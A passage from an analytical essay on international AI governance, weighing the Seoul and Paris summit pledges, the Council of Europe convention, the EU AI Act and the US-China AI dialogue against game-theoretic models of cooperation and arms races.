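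An earlier set of promises was deeper on paper. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, much as each country chooses its own pledge under the Paris Agreement.

### Declarations, a convention and the UN

The Seoul summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. There, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in 2025, about 60 governments and organisations endorsed a statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement was not binding, so free riding doesn't explain their refusal, just as it doesn't easily explain why the United States left the Paris climate agreement.

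The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Unlike the summit declarations, it binds the countries that ratify it. They must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But they have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies and don't have to apply the convention to national security.

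The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that the UN generally can't override governments on technology, and that its need for consensus tends to weaken agreements.

The many signatories to these texts don't necessarily make them broad, because only a few countries can reach the frontier of AI. The Council of Europe's convention is narrower than the US-China dialogue, because China hasn't signed the convention. The UN brings in about 190 other countries, most of which have no frontier AI to restrain. Chatham House says many of them care more about access to the technology than about regulating it.

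These texts are shallow, which fits the models but is weak evidence for them. A UN text could be shallow because member states fear free riding, or because they want different things and all have to agree.

### The EU's law

The EU AI Act is the deepest of these arrangements. It bans some uses of AI and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Regulators can fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and can order a model off the European market.

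Barrett's models don't cover the EU's AI Act, because EU members have courts and regulators that can enforce their common laws. The Act fits Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. It also applies to American companies that want European customers, so the threat of losing that market works much like the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club.

But the Act doesn't cap how capable a model may become. The EU also has few frontier developers, so its members give up less by regulating them than the United States or China would. Even so, Chatham House says France and Germany successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on the models that underlie other AI products. It also says the Act has won little lasting support outside the EU, although many people expected other countries to copy it.

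### Why the two powers have gone no further

In the models, two patient countries that can monitor each other can sustain a deep agreement, so the number of parties doesn't explain why the American and Chinese arrangement is shallow. The same two countries can also go on racing forever, so a shallow arrangement is consistent with the models. But it raises doubts about Barrett's assumption that countries able to talk won't settle for less than they could sustain together.

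The AI arrangements may only need more time. The GCSP piece argues that governments usually begin with narrow, practical steps to reduce risk and build on them later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't sign limits on strategic missiles until 1972. The dialogue between the United States and China is a few months old, and all the other arrangements here date from 2023 or later. These cases are too few and too recent to confirm any of the models.

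If the two governments stop here, impatience may be one reason. Chatham House expects lasting AI governance to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. Trump also has only two years left in office, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and neither leader can be sure that the next president would keep an agreement.

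That kind of uncertainty shouldn't be enough to prevent a deal. With Gan's payoffs, penance deters a breakout if the discount factor is at least 0.37. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 that gave the agreement only even odds of surviving into the next period would still have an effective factor of 0.45. A government that expects the race to end in permanent victory is a much bigger problem. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump said at a press conference after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his term for AI. If he means that the winner stays ahead for good, later punishment would hardly deter a breakout.

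Monitoring is another obstacle. Chatham House says China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. China's caution is understandable. Chow reports that former American officials defend the dialogue partly because it could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such fears can block an agreement even when both sides would benefit from it.

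But inspectors could count chips without seeing model weights, and the September texts on AI don't even mention counting them. Counting may also become harder. Bessent says China has ordered few of the advanced American chips it may still buy, because it is trying to develop its own. Foreign sales records would then reveal less about how many chips China has.

The sources disagree about whether governments see the same dangers. Chatham House argues that an agreement needs a shared assessment of the risks, which countries increasingly lack. The GCSP piece finds that the major powers are converging on four risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control.

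This convergence may not help much with AI restraint. Loss of control is the risk that would most clearly justify slowing down together, but the piece calls it the most debated of the four. The two powers could reduce some of the other risks without slowing down. In May, for example, Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

Governments can also agree that a risk exists but disagree about its size. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", VOA reports. Bessent describes Chinese models as dangerous and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Restraining one's own models looks like a mistake if the danger comes mainly from the rival's. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the talks is to start discussing how each country sees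 the risks.

American officials talk most openly about winning. Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead." Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

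Yet a country that wants to win may still prefer a pause. In Gan's example, control is worth four times as much as survival, but even a country certain to win would get only 2.2 from racing (0.6 × 5 − 0.8), compared with 2.5 from a pause that split control equally. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning would prefer to race only if it thought the chance of catastrophe in a race was below about 21 percent, rather than the 40 percent Gan assumes. So a wish to win is most likely to prevent an agreement when the government also thinks racing is fairly safe.

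The American government's treatment of its own companies suggests the same thing. It could inspect and fine them, so it would ask more of them if monitoring and enforcement were the only obstacles. It may be holding back because China wouldn't be bound by the same rules, but according to Frudd, Trump also told Fox News that he opposes regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

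China's reasons are harder to judge. Its embassy in Washington says the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. British and American analysts are the source of the claims that China rejects inspections and believes it can catch up.
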